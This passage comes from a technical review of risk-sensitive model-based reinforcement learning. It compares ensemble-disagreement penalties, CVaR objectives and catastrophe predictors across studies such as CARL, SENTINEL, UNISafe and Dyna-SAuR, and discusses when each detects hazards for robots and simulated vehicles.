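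The experiment also doesn't test CVaR. A penalty on $u$ treats all disagreement about the next state alike, whereas CVaR responds to it only if it changes the return. Suppose five models disagree by half a metre about where the robot will be in open space, but all predict that it reaches the goal. The returns are all about 5, so CVaR is about 5. Beside an obstacle, the models might disagree by only 5 centimetres, but one of the five predicts a collision. At $\alpha=0.2$, CVaR is the return from that model, $-5$. A penalty proportional to the size of the disagreement would be ten times larger in open space, but a planner using CVaR would avoid the obstacle. The formula for 1R2R also responds to disagreement only if it affects the value, because it multiplies the spread of next states by how much the value changes between them.

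However, CVaR can tell these cases apart only because the models have learned that collisions lower the return. If no model had learned this, their predicted returns beside the obstacle would agree too.

Wang limits the claim to partly observed settings with hard constraints, and says that disagreement penalties work better when the agent sees the full state and the dynamics are smooth. The experiment is good evidence that disagreement is a poor detector of a particular known hazard, but because the collisions were in the data, it doesn't measure how well disagreement detects missing hazards.

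### When unfamiliar and unsafe mean the same thing

Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, got the opposite result from nearly the same penalty. Their planner scores a sequence of actions by

$$\sum_t r_t-\beta\,\omega,$$

where $\omega$ is the variance of the predicted states and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To prevent later steps from dominating, the planner divides the variance at each step by its usual size that far ahead. Each simulated trajectory keeps the same model throughout, so differences between models accumulate.

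One study trained four models to balance a pole on a cart, after deleting all records in which the pole leaned more than 6 degrees to one side. Penalizing disagreement between the models reduced both the time the pole spent in the deleted region and the reward. The study ran each setting with three random seeds and gives the results only in graphs.

The agent clearly detected where its data ended. But safety was measured by time spent in the deleted region, so unfamiliar states counted as unsafe by definition. In Wang's arena, the robot could collide in familiar states, and the penalty didn't help. The two results are compatible because a disagreement penalty keeps an agent near its data, which makes it safer only if the hazards lie outside that data.

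### Learning from failures in other environments

Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, train the ensemble on failures before the agent has to avoid them. Their algorithm, CARL, first trains in varied simulators where crashes are acceptable. It then moves to a target environment, often outside the range of the training environments, and keeps learning there while planning cautiously.

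CARL has two versions. The first ranks plans by the average of the worst half of their predicted returns, which is CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$. The second trains the ensemble to predict catastrophes as well as transitions, and scores a plan $A$ by

$$\overline R(A)-\lambda\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\text{number of models that predict a catastrophe at step }h}{\text{number of models}},$$

where $\overline R(A)$ is the plan's average predicted return. If one of five models predicts a crash at some step, that step adds 0.2 to the sum. Disagreement therefore counts only when it is about whether a catastrophe will happen.

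Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on four simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. In the driving task, the training cars were 0.05 to 0.1 units wide, and the test cars were up to 0.2. With the widest car, only the version with the catastrophe predictor turned the corner, taking it slowly and wide. The other methods hit the edge of the road in nearly every episode.

The CVaR version of CARL was much less reliable than the version with the catastrophe predictor. In a running task where the two-legged "half-cheetah" robot had a disabled front foot, the CVaR version earned a reward of about 750. A planner that maximised the mean earned nearly 1,200, and the version with the catastrophe predictor earned about 1,400 with the fewest catastrophes. When a robot hand had to rotate two balls, the CVaR version dropped them more often than the mean-maximising planner at every ball size. It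 did better at pole balancing, where both versions of CARL beat all the other methods with the longest pole.

The running result may have been poor because training episodes continued after a catastrophe, so the predicted returns may have understated its severity. That can't explain the hand task, where dropping a ball brought a large penalty and ended the episode. For three of the tasks, the comparisons are mostly in graphs, and the reported reward is the best episode during adaptation, which is a poor measure of tail risk. Still, a predictor of recorded catastrophes beat a tail objective that used the same ensemble, even in environments new to both.

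### Separate tail levels for randomness and ignorance

Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *SENTINEL*, make the strongest case for a tail measure over an ensemble. Their agent has no model of transitions. It has four categorical value heads, and each trains on a random third of the agent's experience. Eriksson and colleagues define a *composite risk*, which applies one risk measure to the returns each head predicts and another across the heads:

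$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha_E}\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha_A}(Z\mid\text{head})\big).$$

The level $\alpha_A$ controls aversion to randomness, and $\alpha_E$ controls aversion to disagreement. This is the kind of separate control that 1R2R lacks.

Suppose the four heads give the disaster on the fast route probabilities of 0, 0, 0.02 and 0.06. At $\alpha_A=0.1$, their CVaRs are 100, 100, 80 and 40. The average is 80, which is also the CVaR of the pooled distribution. With $\alpha_E=0.25$, the composite risk uses only the head with the lowest CVaR, so it is 40. If all four heads give the disaster zero probability, the composite risk is 100 for every choice of $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_E$.

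Eriksson and colleagues tested this on a simulated five-lane motorway with ten other cars. These are averages over 20 runs of 100,000 steps, using the same four-head ensemble:

| Objective | Mean return | CVaR at $\alpha=0.25$ | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 26.6 | 20.9 | 617 ± 100 |
| Average of the heads' CVaRs | 26.8 | 21.5 | 646 ± 128 |
| Composite CVaR | 27.4 | 24.2 | 341 ± 44 |

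Aversion to randomness alone did not reduce crashes, but adding aversion to disagreement between models nearly halved them. The difference is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably real. The mean return also rose slightly, which makes sense because the reward discourages unsafe driving.

The crashes happened during learning, so the heads had hundreds of examples. A crash recorded only once would have about a 20% chance of being left out of all four heads' training data, since each head is trained on only a third of the data. SENTINEL is also meant to give less weight to heads that differ a lot from the ensemble's average. That may make the agent more stable, but if only one head has learned to predict a rare crash, its prediction will count for less.

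### Recent systems combine disagreement with known failures

Newer systems use disagreement alongside a description or examples of failure. UNISafe, which Seo and colleagues built around the idea in their car example, combines a classifier trained on labelled failures with a limit on disagreement. It takes over from the robot's ordinary policy if a plan would lead to a known failure or to a transition on which the models disagree too much. To avoid counting ordinary randomness as disagreement, it measures disagreement as the entropy of the models' combined prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions.

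Seo and colleagues set the limit with *conformal prediction*, a method that uses held-out data to control how often a test raises an alarm. It guarantees that most familiar transitions won't raise an alarm, but it can't guarantee that dangerous unfamiliar ones will, because there are no examples of them to calibrate on. Seo and colleagues report that UNISafe prevented failures in three camera-based tasks, including a game of Jenga with a real robot arm, where the data covered few of the ways the tower can fall.

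*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes Dyna-SAuR, a method that starts with a definition of failure and an initial dataset. It trains a safety filter in a learned model, treating failures and high-uncertainty states as equally bad. The filter replaces any action it classifies as unsafe with the nearest acceptable one. The agent then collects real data, retrains the model and filter, and can safely explore a little further.

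Eisele and colleagues compared Dyna-SAuR with three other methods on a pole-balancing task and a walking task, using ten random seeds. Dyna-SAuR reduced failures during training at least 100-fold, with no more than one failure per run in the balancing task. A similar model-based method with no safety filter earned higher rewards in both tasks. Their ablations in the balancing task all keep the limit on uncertainty, so they don't separate its contribution from that of the definition of failure. A falling pole or robot also moves gradually into unfamiliar states, which suits this approach.

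Both Dyna-SAuR and the systems that Frauenknecht and colleagues describe separate uncertainty about the dynamics from randomness in the dynamics. Sampling from a random ensemble member at each step mixes the two, so Frauenknecht and colleagues instead combine the members' predictions into one estimate of the real dynamics. They stop the rollout when too much uncertainty has accumulated. A CVaR planner that used these rollouts would be less likely to treat a lack of knowledge as randomness, but it would still rely on disagreement between the models to determine when to stop them.

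### What each remedy needs

Disagreement needs unfamiliar inputs, and an outcome predictor needs recorded failures. The combinations look like this:

| | Failures in the data | No failures in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar action | A predictor can learn the danger, even if the models agree | Neither gives a warning |
| Unfamiliar action | The models tend to disagree, and a predictor may generalise | Disagreement may deter the agent, whether or not the action is harmful |

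A collision predictor trained on 5,000 safe trips would learn that the probability of disaster is zero, as the ensemble did. Wang recommends checking any risk signal against recorded outcomes before using it, and rejecting those that correlate too weakly with failure. This check is sensible, but it also needs recorded failures. CARL can get them from a simulator if someone thought to include the relevant kind of failure. Since the records contain no collapse of the bridge, an engineer's inspection would be more useful than another hundred models trained on the same trips.
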